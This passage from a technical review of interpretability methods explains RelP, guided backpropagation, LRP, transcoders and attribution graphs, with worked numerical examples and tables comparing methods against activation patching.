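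A two-layer network can show the problem. Let the hidden units be $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2 - x_1$, each followed by a ReLU, and let the outputs be $y_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $y_2 = h_2 - h_1$. At the input (1, 2), both hidden units are active, so $y_1 = 2x_2 = 4$ depends only on $x_2$, and $y_2 = -2x_1 = -2$ depends only on $x_1$.

| Backward rule | Map for $y_1$ | Map for $y_2$ | Cosine similarity of the maps |
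|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | 0.71 |
| Positive weights only | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | 0.89 |

With positive weights only, the map for $y_2$ highlights $x_2$, which has no effect on $y_2$, and misses $x_1$, which determines it. Multiplying ten of these positive matrices gives the maps (1, 10) and (0, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0.995. With the signed matrices, the two maps stay at right angles no matter how many matrices are multiplied.

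Guided backpropagation uses the signed weights but clips the signal at every ReLU, which has a similar effect. In a wide network with random weights, two backward signals with cosine similarity $\rho$ have, after the next layer and its clipping, a similarity of about

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)}{\pi}$$

The similarity between two unrelated outputs starts at 0 and rises to 0.32 after one clipping, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. The plain gradient does not clip the signal, so the similarity stays near 0 in the same network.

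The calculation also indicates that a rule avoids the problem only if negative contributions can cancel positive ones. They can in the plain gradient and in LRP's simplest rule for linear layers, the 0-rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input. LRP's γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, and increasing that weight brings the rule closer to the last row of the table.

### Rules for transformers

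Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compute a component's score as

$$(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{original}})\cdot\rho$$

where $a$ is the component's activation on each prompt and $\rho$ is the coefficient that LRP's backward rules give it on the original prompt. With the ordinary gradient in place of $\rho$, this is attribution patching, and RelP needs no more passes.

The rules leave the forward pass unchanged. On the way back, they treat certain factors as constants, fixed at the values they had on the original prompt:

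| Operation | What it computes | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A sum of value vectors, weighted by a softmax | Attention weights are constants |
| Normalization | The vector divided by a measure of its size | The divisor is a constant |
| Activation function (GELU or SiLU) | $x$ times a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $x$ | The factor is a constant |
| Gated MLP | The product of two numbers for each neuron | The gradient is halved |

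For an activation function, freezing the factor means using $f(x)/x$ instead of the local slope $f'(x)$. That ratio is the average slope between 0 and $x$, which integrated gradients would compute for this one function with a baseline of zero. RelP therefore gets some of the benefit of integration without extra passes.

The halving rule corrects double counting. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 5, gradient times input gives each factor a score of 15, so the scores total 30 although the product is 15. Halving makes the scores 7.5 each. Without it, the score of a path through ten gated MLPs would be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times too large. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that for layers without bias terms, frozen factors and halved gates make the scores add up to the output without numerical integration. They credit the halving rule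 to earlier work on LRP, including AttnLRP (2024), a version of LRP for attention.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe the attention rule but did not use it in their experiments, where the gradient passed through the softmax as usual. Arora and colleagues did freeze the attention weights, so in their version a component scores zero if it only affects which positions a head attends to, through the head's queries or keys. Both methods are called RelP, but they can identify different components as important.

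### What a frozen factor hides

Suppose a normalization layer divides the vector (3, 4) by its root mean square, $\sqrt{(9+16)/2} = 3.54$. The first output is $3/3.54 = 0.85$. Multiplying the vector by any positive number multiplies the divisor by the same number, so the output doesn't change. For any function with this property, the gradient-times-input scores sum to zero. Here they are 0.54 and −0.54, so a method that relies on them fails to account for the output of 0.85. If the divisor is treated as a constant when computing the gradient, the scores are 0.85 and 0, which sum to the output.

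Correct totals do not guarantee correct predictions, as two changes to the vector show:

| Change to the vector | True change in the first output | Gradient estimate | Estimate with the divisor frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) to (−3, 4), same length | −1.70 | −1.09 | −1.70 |
| (3, 4) to (3, 8), longer | −0.35 | −0.54 | 0 |

Freezing is exact when the patch replaces a vector with another of the same length. This plausibly explains why RelP helps most with large patches to the residual stream, where two matched prompts may produce vectors of similar length but different direction. When the patch works by changing the vector's length, the frozen rule misses the effect completely and the gradient gives a better estimate.

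The halving rule has the same limitation. If both factors in $3 \times 5$ fall to zero, the product falls by 15. The halved scores predict this correctly, while the gradient predicts a fall of 30. If only the 3 falls to zero, the product still falls by 15, but now the gradient predicts this correctly and the halved score predicts a fall of 7.5.

### Agreement with activation patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect-object identification (IOI), in eight models. These are the correlations for five of them, with attribution patching first and RelP second in each cell:

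| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.753 / 0.968 | 0.979 / 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.740 / 0.853 | 0.461 / 0.965 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.695 / 0.874 | 0.879 / 0.903 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.391 / 0.769 | 0.942 / 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.230 / 0.549 | 0.395 / 0.569 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons across the eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The gains were largest for the residual stream and MLP outputs, where attribution patching is weakest. In GPT-2 Small, RelP also corrected the estimate for the first MLP layer, which Nanda had singled out as a failure.

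RelP did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the comparison. Its residual-stream scores had a correlation of 0.549 with the real effects, so they explain only about 30% of the variance. One model is not enough to tell whether size is the cause, but this result is a reason not to assume that findings on GPT-2 carry over to larger models.

Correlation also ignores scale. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would still be 1, so these figures are better evidence that RelP ranks components correctly than that it accurately estimates the size of their effects. As the mixed results for GIM showed, the conclusion can also depend on the choice of metric.

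Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then used RelP to rebuild the sparse feature circuits that Marks and colleagues had found for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, but RelP needed only one backward pass.

### Circuits made of plain neurons

Marks and colleagues had needed far more neurons than features to account for the behaviour, which was one argument for learning features. Arora and colleagues questioned such comparisons because they had treated the numbers in an MLP layer's output vector as the neurons. The layer produces that vector by mixing a wider row of activations. The nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which gives individual activations a role that individual output numbers do not have.

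Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked the nodes, replaced everything outside the top-ranked set with its average activation, and measured how much of the preference for the right verb remained. When they ranked by integrated gradients, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, but somewhat larger than circuits of learned features. Ranking by RelP removed this difference. About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness.

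RelP uses a simplified backward pass to choose the neurons, but Arora and colleagues tested the circuits in the original model, so the result doesn't depend on whether the frozen factors describe the network accurately. The advantage over MLP outputs also appeared in two Gemma-2 models. However, RelP did not improve circuits of residual-stream features.

The evidence is weaker for larger components. On the circuit benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, RelP and plain edge attribution patching had the same average distance from the full model's behaviour (CMD) in Llama 3.1, 0.08, although Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method. RelP was clearly better only on the harder science questions, at 0.15 against 0.18, while plain edge attribution patching did better on the easier science questions and the colour questions. The comparison slightly favours RelP because the published figures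 are for its best-performing variant.

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using RelP, they identified 257 neurons, chose 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. This changed the model's top answer as expected for five groups and left it unchanged for the sixth, "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

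Researchers who choose 23 neurons out of 257 by hand may select the ones that fit a particular explanation. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates that step. It uses RelP's backward pass to compute a profile of each neuron, which records the input tokens that drive it and the possible next tokens it promotes. It then groups neurons with similar profiles, and a language model writes a description of each group. A second model predicts the profile from the description alone, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles.

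On the capitals questions, machine-written descriptions scored 0.81 on average for output effects, compared with 0.65 for human labels. For input effects the two were about equal, at 0.77 and 0.78. The comparison favours ADAG because it generates several descriptions and keeps the highest-scoring one. The scores measure how well a description predicts attributions, so an accurate description of a wrong attribution would still score well. Interventions are therefore still needed to check the attributions, and Arora and colleagues report that steering some of ADAG's groups affected a jailbreak that made Llama give harmful medical advice.

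### Ranking first, testing afterwards

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) study Pythia-1B's choice between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". They call RelP a "hypothesis generator" and base their conclusions on interventions.

RelP scored every MLP neuron at one token position over 400 examples in about 40 seconds on a single GPU. The researchers used this ranking and an earlier analysis with a different method to choose 21 candidate neurons, then removed three that made little difference. The final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons process the subject's grammatical number, the head carries it to the end of the phrase, and the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb.

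Yao and colleagues tested the circuit in two ways. Let $G$ be the model's average preference for the right verb, in log probability. $G$ is 3.48 on normal sentences and −3.48 when the subject changes number but the original verb still counts as right.

- To test necessity, they replaced the circuit's activations with their averages. The preference fell to 0.76, so the circuit accounts for $(3.48 - 0.76)/3.48 = 78\%$ of it.
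- To test sufficiency, they copied in the circuit's activations from the sentence with the other subject. The preference fell to −2.29, which is $(3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48) = 83\%$ of the way to a full reversal.

Intervening on every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions, together with the head, gave 83% and 88%, although that set contains about 6,000 times as many neurons as the circuit. The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia (73% and 82%), but failed when an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb.

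All 18 neurons were among the top 35 in RelP's ranking, but this is limited confirmation because RelP had supplied many of the candidates. Integrated gradients, which freezes nothing, provides stronger evidence. It also ranked all 18 in its top 35, and it shared 44 of its top 50 neurons with RelP. RelP's changed rules therefore had not distorted the shortlist for this circuit.

The lower part of the ranking depends on details of the method. Yao and colleagues blocked the gradient through other MLP layers, so each neuron received credit only for effects that did not pass through those layers. Attribution graphs use similar stop-gradients. When Yao and colleagues removed the block, 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did. This disagreement matters little for testing a shortlist, but someone who reads the full ranking as a description of the model could reach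 different conclusions depending on where the gradient stops.

### How well the criterion works

In the two-layer example, guided backpropagation fails the first part of the criterion. At the input (1, 2), its map for $y_2$ is (−1, 1). If this were the slope of a linear model without a constant, the output would be $-1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 1$, but the network's output is −2. The gradient map (−2, 0) gives the right value. Guided backpropagation also cuts different connections for different outputs, so its maps do not describe a single simplified network, whereas RelP freezes the same factors for every output.

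However, exactness alone is easy to achieve, because many linear functions give the right value at one point. For the same input, the map (0, −1) also gives −2, although $y_2$ does not depend on $x_2$ at all. Stating the local model is useful mainly because it shows what the method holds fixed, and so which effects it cannot detect.

Requiring a map to predict the effects of interventions rules out more maps. Raising $x_2$ by 0.5 leaves $y_2$ unchanged, but guided backpropagation predicts a rise of 0.5 and the map (0, −1) predicts a fall of 0.5. On real networks, the result can depend on the test. In the occlusion experiment by Binder and colleagues, guided backpropagation identified influential regions better than the plain gradient did, so a criterion based on that intervention alone would rank guided backpropagation higher, even though it mostly redraws the image.

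RelP meets the first part of the criterion when its rules preserve the total, but whether it meets the second depends on the model and the component. Its correlation with activation patching is 0.992 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Small and 0.549 for the residual stream in Qwen2-7B, and the criterion has no cutoff for how high the correlation must be. The criterion also needs to specify the intervention. The halved score for a gate is exact when both factors are set to zero but off by a factor of two when only one is, so the same rule can pass or fail depending on the intervention.

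## How an attribution graph is built

RelP keeps a model's MLP layers and simplifies the backward pass through them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) instead replaces the MLP layers with a trained substitute made of interpretable features and freezes the other nonlinear parts of the model. On a given prompt, one feature's direct effect on another is then linear, so the gradient measures it exactly. The result is an attribution graph, which traces an answer back through features to the words of the prompt.

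### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoder features are hard to connect when an MLP layer lies between them, because each feature is usually a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A gradient through the layer gives the connection for only one input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature. Patching may show that the connection matters in one sentence, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish ones always do.

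Their answer was the transcoder, a wide network with few active units that learns to imitate an MLP layer. Unlike an autoencoder, it predicts the MLP layer's output from the layer's input $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in $z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines what it responds to. Its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what it adds to the output for each unit of activation. Training minimizes

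$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalizes errors in the output. The second penalizes the total activation, which keeps most features at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

With transcoders in place, no nonlinear layer separates two features at the same word. The earlier feature $s$ adds its decoder vector $d_s$, multiplied by its activation $z_s$, to the residual stream. The later feature $t$ takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector $e_t$. The direct contribution of $s$ to $t$ is therefore

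$$z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

The dot product is fixed after training, so only $z_s$ depends on the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues also took the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly endings of Polish surnames, which suggested the feature's meaning without any example text.

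They also checked whether transcoder features were harder to interpret than autoencoder features. They shuffled 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M and judged each one without knowing its kind. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. The difference is too small to favour transcoders, but there is no sign that using them instead of autoencoders makes features harder to interpret.

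### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues used a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature still reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the true MLP output there, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstruction $\hat y^\ell$ are

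$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The encoder is much the same as before, but each feature now has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to.

Training again combines two losses, added up over all the layers:

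$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_\ell \|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda\sum_\ell\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a^\ell_i\big)$$

In the sparsity loss, $\|W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\|$ is the length of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined into one vector, and $c$ is a constant. Including this length prevents a feature from lowering its penalty by shrinking its activation and enlarging its decoder. Because the tanh function levels off at 1, doubling its input from 3 to 6 raises the penalty by only 0.5%, whereas the earlier penalty would double. This loss therefore comes closer to counting the active features.

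Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders of several sizes for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. These are the figures for the largest of each:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Average number of active features per token | 88 | 235 |
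| Normalized reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The Haiku transcoder has three times as many features as the smaller model's transcoder but nearly twice the reconstruction error, so graphs of Haiku start from a less accurate approximation.

Cross-layer transcoders let features write to several layers because language models often have similar features in successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders reduced them all to features in layer 1. For a capital-city analogy of this kind, the average path from the prompt to the answer was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones.

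Shorter paths are easier to read but may omit something the model does. With ordinary transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of this, so it misdescribes the original model if that model also works that way.

Cross-layer transcoders also need many more decoder weights. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 processor, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9B model would take about 3,844 hours. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used ordinary transcoders to build graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters, so attribution graphs don't require cross-layer transcoders.

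### The replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the transcoder's reconstruction. Its attention layers work as usual. Small errors can build up across layers, because an error in one layer changes the input to the next, and the transcoder was trained only on the original model's activations.

The largest replacement model for the 18-layer network predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew these prompts at random from a public collection of text but, to exclude trivial predictions, kept only those where the original model was right and less than 80% confident. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports a match on about half of the prompts from that collection without mentioning this selection. Agreement on ordinary text could well be higher, since the test left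 out the tokens that are easiest to predict.

Even so, a substitute that disagrees with the original model on half of the harder cases is a weak basis for explaining a particular answer. When the two disagree, the substitute's features explain a token that the original model did not choose. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built the graphs from a corrected version of the substitute.

### The local replacement model

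The correction applies to one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt and make two changes to the replacement model:

- At every layer and word position, they add an error term, $y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$, that makes up the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction.
- They fix the attention weights and the divisors in the normalization layers at the values these had in the original run.

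The result, called the local replacement model, has exactly the same activations and output as the original model on that prompt. For example, if one number in an MLP output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 8.5, an error term of 1.5 is added to bring the total to 10. The same 1.5 would probably be wrong on another prompt, so each prompt needs its own error terms.

The error term makes the sum match the output however poor the transcoder is. If the transcoder predicted 0 instead of 8.5, the error term would be 10 and the sum would still be correct. A poor transcoder leaves more of the computation to the error terms, which nobody can interpret, so the share that runs through them is a more useful measure of quality than the match.

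The local replacement model may work differently from the original model even though their outputs are identical. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which is reliable only near one point. They test for differences by changing features and comparing how the two models respond.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of node. Token embeddings represent the words of the prompt, feature nodes represent features active at a particular position, error nodes represent the error terms, and output nodes represent the logits of likely next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe open-source software for building these graphs. They include output nodes for the ten most likely next tokens, or for fewer if fewer account for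 95% of the probability.

An edge measures the direct effect of a source on a target. For two features at the same position, the transcoder formula gives part of this effect. Attention heads also connect features at different positions. A head multiplies its input from another position by a fixed matrix, called its OV matrix, and by an attention weight. The attention weight normally depends nonlinearly on the prompt, but here it is frozen, so the whole step is linear.

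Let $a_s$ be the source's activation, $d_s^\ell$ the decoder vector with which it writes to layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ the target's encoder vector. The edge is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^\ell)^{\top} J_\ell\, e_t$$

where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the source and the target read. $J_\ell$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. It tells how a change in the residual stream at the source's position, after layer $\ell$, reaches the place where the target reads.

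Backpropagation computes $J_\ell$ with stop-gradients that hold the MLP outputs, attention weights and normalization divisors constant. This leaves only routes made of steps along the residual stream and through attention heads. A step along the stream does not change the vector, and a step through a head multiplies it by the attention weight and the OV matrix. $J_\ell$ is the sum of the resulting products over all routes. Holding the MLP outputs constant limits each edge to the direct effect, and effects through other features appear as paths of several edges.

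A feature's pre-activation is the number it computes before applying its threshold. With everything else frozen, the residual stream at the target is simply the sum of what all the sources have sent there. The target takes the dot product of that sum with its encoder vector, and a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. The pre-activation is therefore

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t} + B_t$$

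Here $B_t$ is the sum of the contributions from the bias terms, which are the same whichever features are active. *Circuit Tracing* omits $B_t$ because its transcoder formulas have no biases, but the transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues and of Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues have them. *Circuit Tracing* also writes the sum with $w_{s\to t}$ instead of $A_{s\to t}$, which contradicts its definition of an edge. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) correctly gives the pre-activation as the sum of the incoming attributions.

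This sum limits what a feature can compute in one step. Suppose a feature should respond whenever two numbers add up to 5. Because each number contributes separately, the pre-activations for 1+4 and 2+3 must have the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4. If the first two are positive, at least one of the others is positive too, so without a higher threshold the feature would also respond to a wrong sum. Ameisen and colleagues found intermediate features in Haiku that overcome this limit. For 36+59, one of them detects a number ending in 6 added to a number ending in 9, then activates features for sums ending in 5.

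### One node with three edges

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions. The target has an encoder vector of (2, 1), a bias of −0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, and the normalization divisor is 1. Its three sources are a feature and an error term at the same word, and a feature at an earlier word with the decoder vector (0, 2). An attention head swaps the two numbers in that decoder vector and multiplies them by a frozen attention weight of 0.5, so (0, 2) arrives as (1, 0).

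| Source | Activation $a_s$ | Vector that arrives | Dot product with (2, 1) | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature at the same word | 3 | (1, −1) | 1 | 3 |
| Feature at an earlier word | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| Error term | – | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The edges add up to 5.5. The bias lowers this to a pre-activation of 5, which is above the threshold, so the target's activation is also 5. Adding the vectors before taking the dot product gives the same total of 5.5. The stream is $3\,(1,-1) + 2\,(1,0) + (-1,\,0.5) = (4,\,-2.5)$, and its dot product with (2, 1) is 5.5.

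The edges give exact changes in the pre-activation, but not always in the activation. Switching off the feature at the earlier word lowers the pre-activation from 5 to 1, a drop equal to its edge of 4. Switching off the other feature as well lowers the pre-activation to −2, a further drop equal to that feature's edge of 3. The activation cannot go below zero, so it falls by only 5 in total, although the two edges add up to 7.

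In practice, software computes all the edges into one target together:

1. It runs the original model on the prompt and stores the activations, attention weights, divisors and error terms.
2. It inserts the target's encoder vector as the gradient at the place where the target reads. For an output token, it uses the token's unembedding vector (its row in the map from stream to logits) minus the average of all such vectors.
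3. It runs a backward pass with the stop-gradients in place.
4. At each earlier point, it takes the dot product of the gradient with what each source wrote there.

Attribution patching needs one backward pass to score every component's effect on the answer. An attribution graph needs a backward pass for each target, because it also shows what activated each feature. Hanna and Ameisen saved time by tracing back from only the 7,500 most influential features. Building a graph then took a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

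### An exact gradient of an approximate model

In an attribution graph, a target's pre-activation changes linearly with each source, so the gradient is the source's exact coefficient. In attribution patching, the gradient only approximates a patch's effect because the original model is nonlinear. The graph's linearity also means that integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give the same edges, saturation cannot distort an edge, and the second-order correction would be zero.

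Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues contrast their exact edge weights with the lower-quality estimates that attribution patching and its extensions provide. Their weights are exact for the replacement model, which only approximates the original network, while attribution patching uses derivatives to estimate effects in the original network itself. Experiments are needed to determine which method better predicts the original network's behaviour.

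Because the attention weights are frozen, an edge can be exact and still mispredict the original model's behavior. In the example, doubling the earlier feature's activation from 2 to 4 should raise the target's pre-activation by 4. But if the stronger feature also makes the head pay more attention to that word, raising the attention weight from 0.5 to 0.75, the feature's contribution goes from 4 to 12. That is a rise of 8, twice what the edge predicts. Hanna and Ameisen state that the direct effects are exact given the model's attention patterns and normalization divisors, and that they ignore any influence on those quantities.

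Attribution graphs automatically meet one requirement of the criterion proposed for modified backward passes, because their gradients are exact for a stated local model. Only experiments can show whether the graphs also predict the effects of interventions on the original network.

### Connections that hold for every prompt

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders to describe connections that hold for all inputs. Each edge between two features has an input-independent part, the virtual weight, which is the dot product of the source's decoder vectors with the target's encoder vector. Ameisen and colleagues found these weights hard to interpret on their own. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them, even though that connection never affects the model's output.

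An attribution graph avoids the problem by including only features that are active on the prompt. To get a similar benefit across many prompts, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together:

$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

Here $i$ is the source and $j$ is the target. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this adjustment removed many unrelated connections. But some extremely small virtual weights then ranked highly, which suggests that the ranking depended heavily on which features occur together. The adjustment also handles inhibition badly, because a source that reliably suppresses a target is rarely active when the target is. General connections therefore remain harder to interpret than a graph of a single prompt.

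### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the answer through all paths. They take the absolute values of the edges and divide them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these shares, multiplying the shares along each path and adding up all the paths gives

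$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose the answer's logit has an edge of 3 from a feature and an edge of −1 from an error node. The feature has an edge of 4 from a word and an edge of 1 from a second error node. By absolute value, the feature supplies 0.75 of the logit's input and the word supplies 0.8 of the feature's, so the word's influence on the answer is $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. The two error nodes have influences of 0.25 and 0.15.

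Two scores summarize how much of a graph the error nodes leave unexplained. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts from words rather than error nodes, which is 0.6 here. The completeness score also counts partial explanations. It is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. Here it is $(1 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times 0.8)/1.75 = 0.77$.

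On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the graph for "telephone" had a replacement score of 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with ordinary ones. Completeness was nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. The cross-layer transcoders therefore mainly increased the share of unbroken paths from the prompt to the answer.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared newer transcoder designs on 100 prompts and reported replacement scores of about 0.58 to 0.62, with completeness around 0.9. A higher replacement score does not always mean a more accurate transcoder. The paper found that the design with the worst reconstruction ranked second on this score because it kept more features active, which gave influence more routes to follow.

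Pruning keeps the most influential nodes that together hold about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that hold about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand. With these settings, the number of nodes typically falls about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, for a loss of about 20% of the behaviour explained. The trade-off for one acronym prompt was as follows:

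| Share of node influence kept | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

Ameisen and colleagues calculate the 20% loss from the graph by counting the pruned nodes as errors, not by removing them from the original model and measuring its answers. Absolute values can also mislead. If a node receives +5 from one source and −5 from another, the two cancel, but each still counts as half of the node's input.

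### From prompt to "DAG"

In one of the main examples in *Circuit Tracing*, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with the single token "DAG". The organization is invented, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the acronym.

Researchers have to interpret the pruned graph by hand. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, then group features that play the same role. For example, three features are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues group them into one "supernode" because only the word's first letter, D, matters here and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes.

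Three main paths run up the graph from the prompt, one for each remaining word of the name. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate letter features, which promote the word's first letter in the right position. The letter features for "Digital" promote a D at the start, and those for "Analytics" promote an A in second place. The edges between the word features and the letter features pass through attention heads, which carry the information to the end of the prompt.

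Features for saying "DA" followed by another letter then receive input from both the "Digital" and the "Analytics" paths. Later features for saying "DAG" raise the logit of the answer. "Analytics" affects the answer mostly through these intermediate features, which lie in layer 13 and above. Each group of word features also has a direct edge to the answer, which passes through attention heads but no other features.

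The model must also detect that the text calls for an acronym and already contains its first letter. The graph contains features that are active inside an acronym and features that are active after an N at the start of one, and both have positive edges to "DAG".

The published diagram is simpler than the graph behind it. Ameisen and colleagues leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, and they chose not to measure how much of the answer the remaining groups of features account for. Their interventions on these groups test particular steps of the explanation, but not whether it is complete.

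"National" has almost no influence in the graph, although its initial is the only letter of the acronym already in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by affecting where the attention heads attend. The model may need it to work out that "Digital" comes next, but the graph cannot show this because its edges are computed with the attention weights held fixed.

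## How attribution graphs are checked by intervention

The local replacement model behind an attribution graph matches the original model's answer but may compute it differently. For example, a model might multiply two activations, 2 and 3, to get 6, while a transcoder adds them to get 5 and a fixed error term of 1 makes up the difference. If the 2 becomes a 3, the original model's output rises to 9, but the replacement model's rises only to 7.

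Ameisen and colleagues treat an attribution graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. They call agreement under such changes "mechanistic faithfulness".

### Changing a feature in the original model

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, which makes it awkward to change. Adding more of it at every layer during a run could count its effect twice, because what it writes to layer 2 may already help to cause the activity it reconstructs in layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

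1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its MLP outputs and attention weights.
2. Choose a range of layers and, in each one, replace the feature's contribution to the stored MLP output with a changed one, such as its negative.
3. Hold the MLP outputs in that range at the edited values. Let the later layers compute their own outputs, with the attention weights still frozen.
4. Compare the later features and the answer with those of the ordinary run.

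This procedure guarantees part of the result. Within the range, only the edit changes the MLP outputs, so a feature that reads its input there must respond as its direct edge predicts. If feature A excites B, B excites C and C promotes the answer, lowering A will lower B almost automatically. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether C also falls and the answer becomes less likely.

For the acronym "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues set each group of features to the opposite of its normal value. Reversing the features for a word lowered the matching letter features, and reversing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" lowered the later features for "DA".

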